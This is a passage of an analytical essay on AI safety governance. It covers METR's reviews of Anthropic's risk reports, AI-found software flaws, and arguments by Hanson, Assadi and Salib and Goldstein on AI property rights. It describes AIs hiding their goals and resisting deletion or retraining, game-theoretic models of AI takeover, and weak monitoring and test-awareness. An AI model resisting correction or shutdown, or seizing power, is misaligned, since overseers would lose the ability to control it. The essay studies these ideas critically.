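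The voluntary framework is private too. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised it in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote that piece, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers. He thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use such a power to favour a political party or a company the president's family has invested in.

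The episode therefore shows that a government can act against a commercial AI within hours. It is weaker evidence that a government will act when it should. The order also dealt with hackers misusing a model. That is an easier problem than an AI with aims of its own, because the model did not resist being switched off.

### Whether restraint survives competition

Anthropic had long promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do so unilaterally. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk, now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants every company to be required to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He credits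 it with requiring regular public risk reports and with giving senior executives and the board points at which they can veto a big advance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility. His wider strategy is to push other companies to develop AI carefully by showing that it is possible, which he thinks works far better from the front of the field. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reprints a reply in which Amodei also lists restraints that cost the company money. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards. In the meantime, it gave them to selected partners, who used them to secure their systems. Amodei estimates that the delay probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

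Anthropic held back its best product for about four months despite heavy competition, which is evidence for the institutional argument. But Anthropic chose that delay and could end it at any time. It gave up the promise that would have bound it in circumstances it couldn't foresee. Institutions are supposed to supply binding restraint, because voluntary restraint tends to be weakest when holding back would hurt a company most.

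On September 12 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei may still have been sincere, because a company that slows down alone loses ground, so he has reason to want a general slowdown while his staff go as fast as they can.

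David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October, writes in his resignation essay that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough, and that people need to look past specific rules and new laws to culture. This is one person's account, though he was well placed to judge. Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that people determined to game a rule will find a way.

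Legislatures feel competition too. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cited the EU's AI Act as an example of regulation that slows the use of AI where mistakes are serious. Most of the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps from December 2026, so European lawmakers could still move quickly against an obvious harm. The high-risk duties remain law, but their delay counts against the prediction that high-stakes uses will reliably get regulated as they appear.

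### Why METR judged the risk low

An AI company could be safe because its safeguards work or because its models cannot yet do much damage. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence about which explanation is correct.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, where the previous report had said "very low". The case has several parts:

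- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm undetected.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic does not know about, and that shows up across most situations, is very unlikely. The evidence comes from earlier models, from adversarial training experiments, from how Anthropic trained these models and from tests of their behaviour.
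- If a model is misaligned anyway, monitoring and other barriers may prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic is less confident about the worst case, in which misalignment is pervasive and unknown. It rates the resulting harm as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic's overall rating was right. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so the fact that Anthropic found none is less reassuring. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public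 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is close to the opposite of what would support the institutional argument. If current models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, they will become more dangerous as they improve unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. The safeguards may be adequate, but the safety of current models is little evidence of that.

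METR had found similar weaknesses before. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed mainly because models' ability to recognise a test may weaken Anthropic's assessment of their alignment. In May METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a staff survey in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions but accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation also supported it.

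By November the safety margin looked thinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself, and it had updated the one for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

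METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had far better access for the November work. Anthropic supplied it with internal data over about eleven weeks and let it interview staff. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. That is a sensible commercial reason, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

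In October Anthropic also announced employee-level access for a small team from METR, and compared the arrangement with bank examination. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is. He says that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examinations are also compulsory, whereas Anthropic invited METR in.

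### Finding flaws and fixing them

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends mostly on downstream defences, and repairing software is a direct test of that claim. AI has recently become very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start by giving selected organisations early access to its Mythos model.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. In the project's early months, The Next Web reported that people had confirmed 1,726 flaws, 1,094 of them of high or critical severity, and had patched only 97. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported the security firm VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had been fixed. The true rate could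 be higher or lower, because VulnCheck also says that Anthropic's published figures are inconsistent and cover only a small fraction of its findings.

Large companies did better at patching software flaws. Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Much of the backlog of unpatched flaws is in open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteers even when banks and hospitals run it. Patching seems to get faster where there are paying customers and a security department, and to lag elsewhere.

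Software flaws do harm only when someone exploits them, and attackers exploit only about 1.4% of those recorded, according to VulnCheck figures that the French technology site Clubic reported in November. That share had hardly changed even though the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, because attackers also have AI and could have gained an advantage over defenders.

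But the total has doubled, so a steady share means about twice as many flaws are being exploited, or roughly 1,400 for 2026. And the share is low partly because human criminals have limited time and reuse whatever already works. A large group of AI agents looking for a way into one particular system might try many of the flaws that criminals ignore.

### The steamboat precedent

Optimists can reply that institutions always look inadequate at first and catch up later. The regulation of American steamboats is a fair test of this claim because the dates and deaths are well recorded. John G. Burke describes its history in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966).

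In 1816 a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Washington* on the Ohio River and killed several people. More explosions followed, but Congress passed no safety law until 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred. That law required inspections and treated a burst boiler as evidence of the owner's negligence. It didn't define a safe boiler or require inspectors to know much about boilers, and explosions continued. By the end of 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents had counted 233 explosions and more than 2,500 deaths. In 1852 Congress passed a law that required pressure tests and licensed engineers and created a proper federal inspection service. Deaths fell, although an explosion on the *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people in 1865.

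The first law that worked reasonably well came 36 years after the first boiler disaster and 14 years after the first attempt at a law. It took that long because owners objected, many politicians doubted that the federal government could interfere with private property, and experts disagreed about why boilers burst until the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated with federal money.

The country could survive a long delay in making steamboat boilers safe because each explosion destroyed only one boat. Everyone knew when an explosion had happened, and the survivors could keep debating the remedy. The boilers of 1852 were also similar enough to those of 1816 that the earlier lessons still applied, and they worked the same way whether or not an inspector was on board.

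None of this is assured with AI. METR found that Anthropic's models had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. At that speed, a delay of 14 years between a bad law and a good one would span many generations of models, and lessons from the early ones might not apply to the later ones. The break-ins of 2026 did at least provide an early warning with little harm, and the responses took hours or months, not decades. But those responses were mostly changes to testing procedures and private agreements. After a catastrophe that removed people's ability to respond, nobody could pass the equivalent of the 1852 law.

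### What would change this assessment

The institutional claim would look stronger if a well-informed reviewer judged a model capable of causing a catastrophe but still rated the risk low because of the safeguards. It would also look stronger if a company held back a model under a published rule while a competitor released one, or if Congress replaced private bargains with public criteria that courts could review. In software, the key measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers fix within a few months, especially in open-source projects.

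The case would look weaker if outside evaluators with good access still missed incidents for half a year, or if companies kept revising their thresholds around the time their models reached them. Another postponement of the EU's high-risk duties before December 2027 would also count against it, as would a rise in the share of flaws that attackers exploit. The worst sign would be serious harm from a model that a company was using only internally, after reviewers had warned about it and nobody outside the company had the authority to stop it.

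## Law and property rights without shared values

The safeguards discussed so far depend on people catching a misbehaving AI and stopping it. The economist Robin Hanson makes an argument that he expects to hold even after AIs become far more capable than people. He thinks AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that people can be safe by living under the same law. If he is right, the furniture maker needn't care whether her purchasing agent's goal is discounts or the greatest good of all, as long as it has to pay for what it takes.

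### Choosing a country to retire to

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived ones that ranked below people and had no values of their own. Experts at a workshop around the same time were happy to have powerful robots but insisted that they have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups and compared the choice to emigrating. He argued that someone who had to emigrate would look for a nation where she could earn a good living and buy things cheaply without much fear of thieves, rather than choosing one because its people were stupid and sickly or because of how they answered a survey about values.

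While robots are about as capable as people, Hanson would want them to be capable and law-abiding. Once they are far more capable, people will be more like a pensioner choosing a country to retire to, who has no skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect her savings. Hanson's condition is that robots use the same law with people as with one another. This matters because robots would have their own reasons to maintain a law that protected everyone's contracts and bank accounts, while only people would have a reason to defend a separate law for protecting people.

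Hanson developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had written that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster, even if it was merely indifferent to human existence. Hanson could find only three reasons to fear such an AI, and he thought all three applied equally to foreigners.

Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so they feared strangers and had good reason to kill an unexpected one on sight. Since then people have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between parties who have little in common, as long as each side knows what behaviour to expect and can translate what the other says. Hanson is right that people trade peacefully with others whose religion or politics they detest. But human strangers are alike in ways that matter to a court. They dislike prison, they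 can't copy themselves, and none of them is stronger than the police.

Another fear is that richer newcomers will outbid us. When cars replaced horses, people who loved working with horses could expect lower wages, and the horses did far worse, because most were no longer worth the cost of keeping. Hanson points out that different values help here, because if robots prefer mountain views, they will leave the sea views to us. He also thinks that modest savings today could support many descendants, provided their property is secure.

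Hanson takes the remaining risks, war and theft, more seriously. He says that people have greatly reduced both over the last few centuries by making commitments and monitoring one another, and that empathy with distant foreigners contributed little. So he would work on better commitments and monitoring. When readers took him to mean that robots were harmless, he added that robots' values do matter, but that worrying about them distracts people from more useful precautions. He recommends that people and robots live among each other, so that alliances include both, and that they use the same institutions.

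### Living on savings

Simple arithmetic shows how much Hanson's answer to the second fear requires. Suppose the furniture maker sells her workshop and retires on a fund *F*, which earns a return *g* each year. At the end of the first year she pays living costs *C*, and these rise at a rate *p* every year after that. If *g* is higher than *p*, she would need *C* / (*g* − *p*) today to cover all her future bills. Her fund therefore lasts indefinitely only if

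*C* ≤ (*g* − *p*) × *F*

Suppose the fund is 100, her first-year living costs are 4, and an AI boom raises her return to 30%. If her costs rise by 25% a year, she can afford first-year costs of up to 5, so the fund lasts. If they rise by 27%, she can afford only 3, so the fund eventually runs out.

She might not notice the problem for a long time. After one year she has 126 in both cases. Her next bill is 5 in the first case, slightly less than 4% of the fund, and 5.08 in the second, slightly more than 4%. In the second case the fund grows for 55 years, but she can't pay the bill for year 60.

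Very fast growth therefore doesn't guarantee her a comfortable retirement, which depends on how far her return exceeds the rise in her costs. If living costs rose by 25% a year, a return of 28% would not be enough for her. AIs could narrow that gap by competing for the land and electricity she wanted, which would raise her costs quickly. Her return might also lag behind economic growth. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) observes that industrialists started with much less than landowners but rapidly overtook them because factories earned far more than land. Owners of today's assets might similarly miss much of the growth.

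The example also optimistically assumes that she has savings worth 25 years of living costs. Most people have far less, so they would depend on public support, and therefore on keeping some political influence.

The fund must also stay safe from seizure. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a world run by "ems", computer copies of human brains that typically run about a thousand times faster than humans. In his outline for MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, all humans soon have to retire, but collectively they are rich and rapidly getting richer. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, so many generations would pass in one human year that the chance for the year would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and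 could say little about what would follow the first year or two.

Caplan's figure implies about a hundred generations a year, each with the same independent risk. That may be too pessimistic, since a custom that has survived a thousand generations is probably sturdier than a new one. But people would lose everything the first time the custom failed. Keeping the risk below 1% in a human year would require each generation's risk to be below about 0.01%, so property that is secure by human standards might not be nearly secure enough.

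### Why would the powerful obey?

Grace mostly agrees with Hanson about a world where AI improves in steps and no single AI outgrows society, because she thinks rules are easier to check than values. People can't predict how a cleverer agent will pursue its goal, so they can't easily tell from its behaviour whether it has the goal they wanted. They can more easily tell whether it kept a simple promise. People already treat companies this way. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gave its staff their breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks best served everyone's values.

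Grace also thinks shared values would be much better if people could get them. You benefit from trading with the world economy, but you would benefit far more if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. If the first advanced AI were so powerful that only its programmer had any say, she thinks the AI's values would matter most.

Her argument is a good reason to give AIs clear rules while people can still punish violations. Carlsmith asks about the time after that, when AIs hold most of the hard power. He thinks Hanson takes it for granted that legal and social incentives will still protect people then. Hanson has accused pessimists of "othering" AIs, or fearing them because they are different, but this doesn't answer Carlsmith's question. Carlsmith finds something uncomfortable and important in the charge, but he replies that tolerance never required anyone to trust a neighbour who wanted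 to kill their children.

The science fiction writer David Brin argued in response to Hanson's 2009 essay that elites used their power to cheat for most of the last six thousand years, and that fair markets appeared only where somebody stopped them. He thinks rivalry among many AIs might again stop the powerful from cheating, but that it couldn't under a singleton, an agent or coalition so strong that no other can check it. To protect people, the law must therefore also prevent anyone from gaining that much power.

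Developers might instead train AIs to respect the law for its own sake. In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, a sceptical essay about whether property will survive superintelligence, one commenter expects companies to train AIs much as they would instruct a good remote worker, including telling them not to break national law. He thinks there will be little time to change this approach before superintelligence arrives, so money and ownership may carry over. Another commenter answers that models that cheat at programming tasks have not really absorbed the rules they already have. The hope is reasonable, but it relies on successful alignment, whereas Hanson's argument is interesting because it is supposed to work when alignment fails.

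### Property as a focal point

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would have a reason to respect human property even when they could easily win a war. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He would allow AIs with lasting goals to earn wages, make contracts and own things, and he expects them to come to rely on property for the same reasons people do. Property settles who may use what without a fight and gives everyone a reason to work and invest. He points readers to Hanson's 2009 essay, "Prefer Law to Values".

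Secure property is then a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to. If some AIs seized everything people owned, the other AIs would have to wonder whether they were next. They would invest and work less, so even the thieves would find less to buy. Assadi thinks this could restrain an AI that wanted only paperclips, if earning money to buy them looked safer than revolution. For this to work, the AIs don't have to like people or need their labour. He contrasts his argument with a similar proposal from Salib and Goldstein (2026), which he says assumes that AIs will want to hire people.

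Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because an economic catastrophe would follow once nobody trusted property rights.

Assadi's historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population. Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

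Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, as Assadi acknowledges, so the loss of property rights can't explain the whole collapse. And the Bolsheviks threatened almost every owner at once. War Communism is good evidence that abolishing property in general is ruinous, but much weaker evidence of what happens when a government robs one group and leaves everyone else alone. The Alaska example is closer to that case, but it is hypothetical, and an Ohioan can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position.

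### Three ways to leave people out

Assadi considers three arrangements that might suit AIs better. The first is property rights only for a single supreme AI, which would have no other agents to reassure. He concedes that his argument fails in that case, but he thinks it unlikely because it would probably require an explosive burst of self-improvement, which he gives a 5–10% chance.

The second is property only for the AIs that are best at coordinating. If they could make perfectly reliable agreements with one another, they wouldn't need property to keep the peace. Assadi expects them to be better at this than people but not perfect, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He adds that great differences in sophistication rarely lead to robbery within one legal system. For example, Amazon doesn't seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he understands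 nothing of its corporate structure. But the seller is protected by courts and police that Amazon doesn't control.

The third and most serious rival is a system in which all AIs have property rights and no people do. Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against people when they could form many other coalitions, including some with people. He thinks the surest way to unite them would be to deny them rights, and cites the massacres that followed some slave revolts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property and take ours without inconsistency, just as a farmer can take his hen's eggs without anyone concluding that he is a thief.

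In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asks why AIs couldn't take property only from owners who do nothing useful, since AIs that still did useful work would then have no reason to worry. Assadi answers that they would have a reason, because better AIs will eventually make them obsolete too. An AI that expects to live off its savings one day has reason to oppose a rule that lets others take property from owners who aren't useful.

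Filan then imagines top AIs that make up 60% of the workforce and will never become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still hesitate, because the weaker 40% might fear for themselves and go on strike. Filan points out that the top AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. Neither has much evidence about who would win.

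Assadi's best argument is that fear of becoming obsolete gives AIs a selfish reason to protect owners who have nothing to offer. But this applies only to AIs that expect to outlast their usefulness and still want something they can buy. An AI whose successor will pursue the same goals loses little by becoming obsolete. Filan also notes that people don't spare pigs in the hope that future AIs will follow their example. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about such AIs, whereas AIs will know that stronger ones are coming.

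Assadi adds that wages would encourage companies to solve alignment, since a company could recover its training costs only from an AI willing to hand over its pay. Filan replies that a company able to train such an AI could probably align it to do anything else. Assadi accepts that property rights would then add little at first, but he expects values to drift as later AIs replace the early ones, and wants the rights in place before that happens.

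He puts the risk of extinction or something comparably bad at roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. The law today treats AIs as property, so by his own estimate the default carries the higher risk.

### What happened to weaker owners

Assadi argues that conquerors have taken everything less often than pessimists suppose. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles. The Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. The British left many Indian princes in place, and the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands until 1948, after the British had left.

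In all these cases the conquered people were useful. Peasants paid taxes, and ruling through a local prince was cheaper than keeping a garrison. Assadi himself says that the Spanish ennobled the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run. His argument about AIs has to hold when people aren't useful for anything, so these examples don't test it.

A different episode in British India supports him better. In the 1850s the East India Company annexed several princely states, including Jhansi and Awadh. The annexations alarmed other rulers and helped provoke the revolt of 1857. The following year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights. Other owners did conclude that they might be next, and the conqueror did back down, but only after a bloody war. People might be unable to fight such a war against superhuman AIs.

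Assadi accepts that total expropriation in Tasmania was probably rational for the British colonists. They took the island in the early nineteenth century and killed many of its Aboriginal inhabitants. The colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died, though Aboriginal Tasmanians live in the state today. Assadi attributes the expropriation to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system. He also says that the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but this is too strong. George Augustus Robinson, the colony's agent, spent years travelling among them and talked many of them into leaving, which shows that they could make a bargain even though they had no means of enforcing it.

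The Cherokee came much closer to sharing a legal system with their neighbours. They had treaties with the United States and a government modelled on the American one, and many had taken up modern farming, as President Jefferson's policy encouraged. White settlers invaded their land anyway. President Jackson's government abandoned Jefferson's policy. In 1838 the army began forcing the remaining Cherokee west to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

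Assadi thinks this expropriation was irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and later wars became costlier. He may be right about the total cost, but most of it fell on people other than those who gained the land. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery, and the winners did not conclude that their own farms would be taken next. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers unjust but economically rational, would have taken most of the land through partly coerced sales. People might therefore avoid total expropriation by AI and still lose nearly everything.

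Governments have also robbed particular groups that had lived under the same law as everyone else. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land, and the gentry who bought much of it felt secure enough to build houses there. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 Japanese Americans out of their homes. Many lost farms and businesses, while their neighbours' property stayed safe. A just government can also end one group's property rights while leaving others' intact, as the abolition of American slavery shows. Abolition ended an enormous class of property without compensating most of the owners, and factories and banks in the North kept operating.

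Expropriating one group can be disastrous when that group does much of the work. Idi Amin expelled most of Uganda's Asians in 1972 and gave their businesses to his supporters, who ruined many of them. Retired people living on dividends would be more like the monks, because they would do little that the AIs needed and would be easy to distinguish from other owners. This history counts against Assadi's claim that robbing people would make AIs' own property insecure. His best remaining reply is that an English squire had no reason to think he would ever become a monk, whereas an AI may well expect to become obsolete.

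### Who enforces and amends the law

The US Supreme Court even sided with the Cherokee, holding in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Jackson did nothing to enforce it.

Hanson and Assadi assume that somebody keeps property registers, hears disputes and enforces judgments. AIs will probably come to do much of this work because they will be faster and cheaper. *Liberty by Design* warns that better laws won't control an executive branch that runs on superintelligence unless oversight and enforcement improve too. It proposes using AI for some of the oversight. Assadi likewise hopes that AIs would stop one another from robbing people, since a robbery might undermine the whole system. But that gives them a reason to intervene only when they think the robbery threatens AIs too.

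Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to mice who legally own a city that humans run. They say we can expect the mice to end up with no real power, even if we can't predict the date of the revolution. Human law does let some owners keep property they couldn't defend, such as a baby who inherits a fortune that trustees manage for her. But she relies on judges who care about children and were once children themselves, which would not be true of AI judges.

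In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more hopeful comparison. Americans on six-figure salaries pay roughly 20% of their income to support old people, most of whom they have never met, because paying tax is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. He thinks AIs might support people for the same reason, if the terms were reasonable. The comparison is imperfect, though, because pensioners vote in large numbers and most workers expect to grow old.

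AIs could change the law, so they might not need to break it. Suppose a legislature that depended on AI advisers taxed every plot of land on what it would earn as a data centre site. The tax would apply equally to people and AIs, so it would satisfy Hanson's condition of one law for both, and no AI would see it as a threat to property in general. The tax on the retired furniture maker's home would rise every year along with the value of computing. It would eventually exhaust her fund even if it only made her living costs grow by 27% a year instead of 25%.

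## Trade and bargaining between people and AIs

Retired owners are safe only as long as AIs choose to respect their property. People who can still sell something to AIs have a second protection, because an AI that destroys them loses a trading partner. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, build a proposal on this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They accept more of the pessimist's argument than most optimists do. They expect capable AIs to be misaligned and good at strategy, and they think catastrophic conflict is likely under present law. But they think a change in the law could make peace the better choice for both sides.

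### Why both sides would attack

Their model treats humanity as one player and AI as the other. Each can attack the other or ignore it and get on with its own projects. People "attack" an AI if they delete it, retrain it or take total control of it. An AI attacks if it tries to stop people permanently from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein choose these payoffs for illustration:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
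|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases. People face the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

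Only the order of the numbers matters. That order depends on three assumptions: the winner takes what the loser had, fighting destroys a lot, and striking is better than being struck. The last is the most doubtful. If each side could still hit back hard after a surprise attack, as the nuclear powers can, striking first would gain much less. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

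They think present law pushes people and AIs into this game. An AI is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at will, with the backing of the police and courts. A company has good reason to do so, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company also gets most of the benefit from replacing the AI, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone the AI expects to help the company. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent understood this, it would know that it could not keep any money for its own projects, and that she would replace it if it admitted that it cared only about discounts. Threatening it with punishment would do little to deter it, because it would already expect deletion.

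### Which rights might help

The obvious remedy is to protect AIs from the worst treatment, for example with a right not to be deleted. In the model, owners would still make the AI work almost entirely for them, but it would obey because it would get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by fighting. People would keep exploiting it because, if the AI obeyed, they would get 3,500, compared with 3,000 from leaving it alone.

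Salib and Goldstein don't trust this arrangement. It works only while people keep exploiting the AI, since an AI left alone would do better by attacking. It is also fragile, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no protection of this kind could keep the peace. And since every improvement in the AI's treatment leaves people with less, the AI would have reason to expect them to break the arrangement.

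One proposal would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. A contract not to fight would be useless, because after a successful takeover there would be no court left to hear the case. But a court can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide it.

Each of these exchanges gives both sides 3 in the model, compared with 1 if they don't trade. That is tiny next to 5,000, but a side can win a war only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001. The payoffs are then as follows:

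- If both keep trading, each gets more than 5,000.
- If one attacks a peaceful partner, the attacker gets 5,000 and the partner gets nothing.
- If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. With trade, an AI that expects peace does better by keeping it, but one that expects an attack should still attack, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, because giving up the chance to exploit them would show that people were serious.

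Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic is weaker than it looks because it leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later payoffs less than earlier ones. They say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but extra rounds may never be enough. If each exchange is worth *d* times the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which is only 300 when *d* is 0.99 and exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by about 20% a year and still meet this condition, which seems plausible. With one exchange a year, it would have to discount by less than about 0.06% a year. Larger or more frequent trades would help, and Salib and Goldstein do imagine billions of them. But the discount also has to account for the chance that people run out of things to sell.

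The model also includes no payoffs after one side wins, although a victorious AI would go on producing things. Suppose it could earn 2 per round without people. An attack would bring it 5,000 plus 2 per round, and trade would take 5,000 rounds to overtake that. If it could earn 3 per round on its own, trade would never catch up. So the case for peace depends on how much people add to what the AI could produce without them.

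Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, although Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914. But in all these cases each side could make things the other wanted, and people might stop being able to make things that AIs want.

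### How powerful the AI is

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three groups by power. People can reliably control a low-power AI whatever its goals, so rights make little difference to safety. A high-power AI could defeat people with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trading with them, so rights make no difference there either ("We are dead either way"). Their proposal for AI rights is aimed at the moderate-power AIs in between, which might win a war but could also lose it. They think this group is wide and could include AIs that are better than people at everything.

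Salib and Goldstein admit that rights could make things worse if a moderate-power AI used its earnings to become a high-power one. They would therefore deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves, keep their activities private, or buy weapons or political influence. They might also require AIs to disclose how they use computing power. Fines could deter an AI that had something to lose, but they would have to be severe even for breaches that do no immediate harm, because those breaches may bring the AI closer to being uncontrollable. Salib and Goldstein even suggest a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover, since losing the chips would probably hurt AIs more than people.

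They conclude that rights, where they matter at all, are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. But this follows largely from the assumption that moderate-power AIs will attack if they don't get rights. If owners could have kept such an AI under control, giving it money and legal protection would reduce safety. Many people also expect AIs to go from moderate to high power simply because developers keep improving them. Safety would therefore depend heavily on the duties, and somebody would have to catch AIs that broke them.

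### Do different values lead to war?

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports the same rights for a slightly different reason. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Assadi's employer, Mechanize, expects the first AIs with goals of their own to be too weak to seize power. He thinks they will have reason to hide what they want as long as their owners can shut them down or change them. If the law let them earn and spend money, they could pursue their goals openly. Like Assadi, he thinks owning property could restrain even an AI that wanted only paperclips, at least while it was about as capable as a person. He would still keep some controls on AIs.

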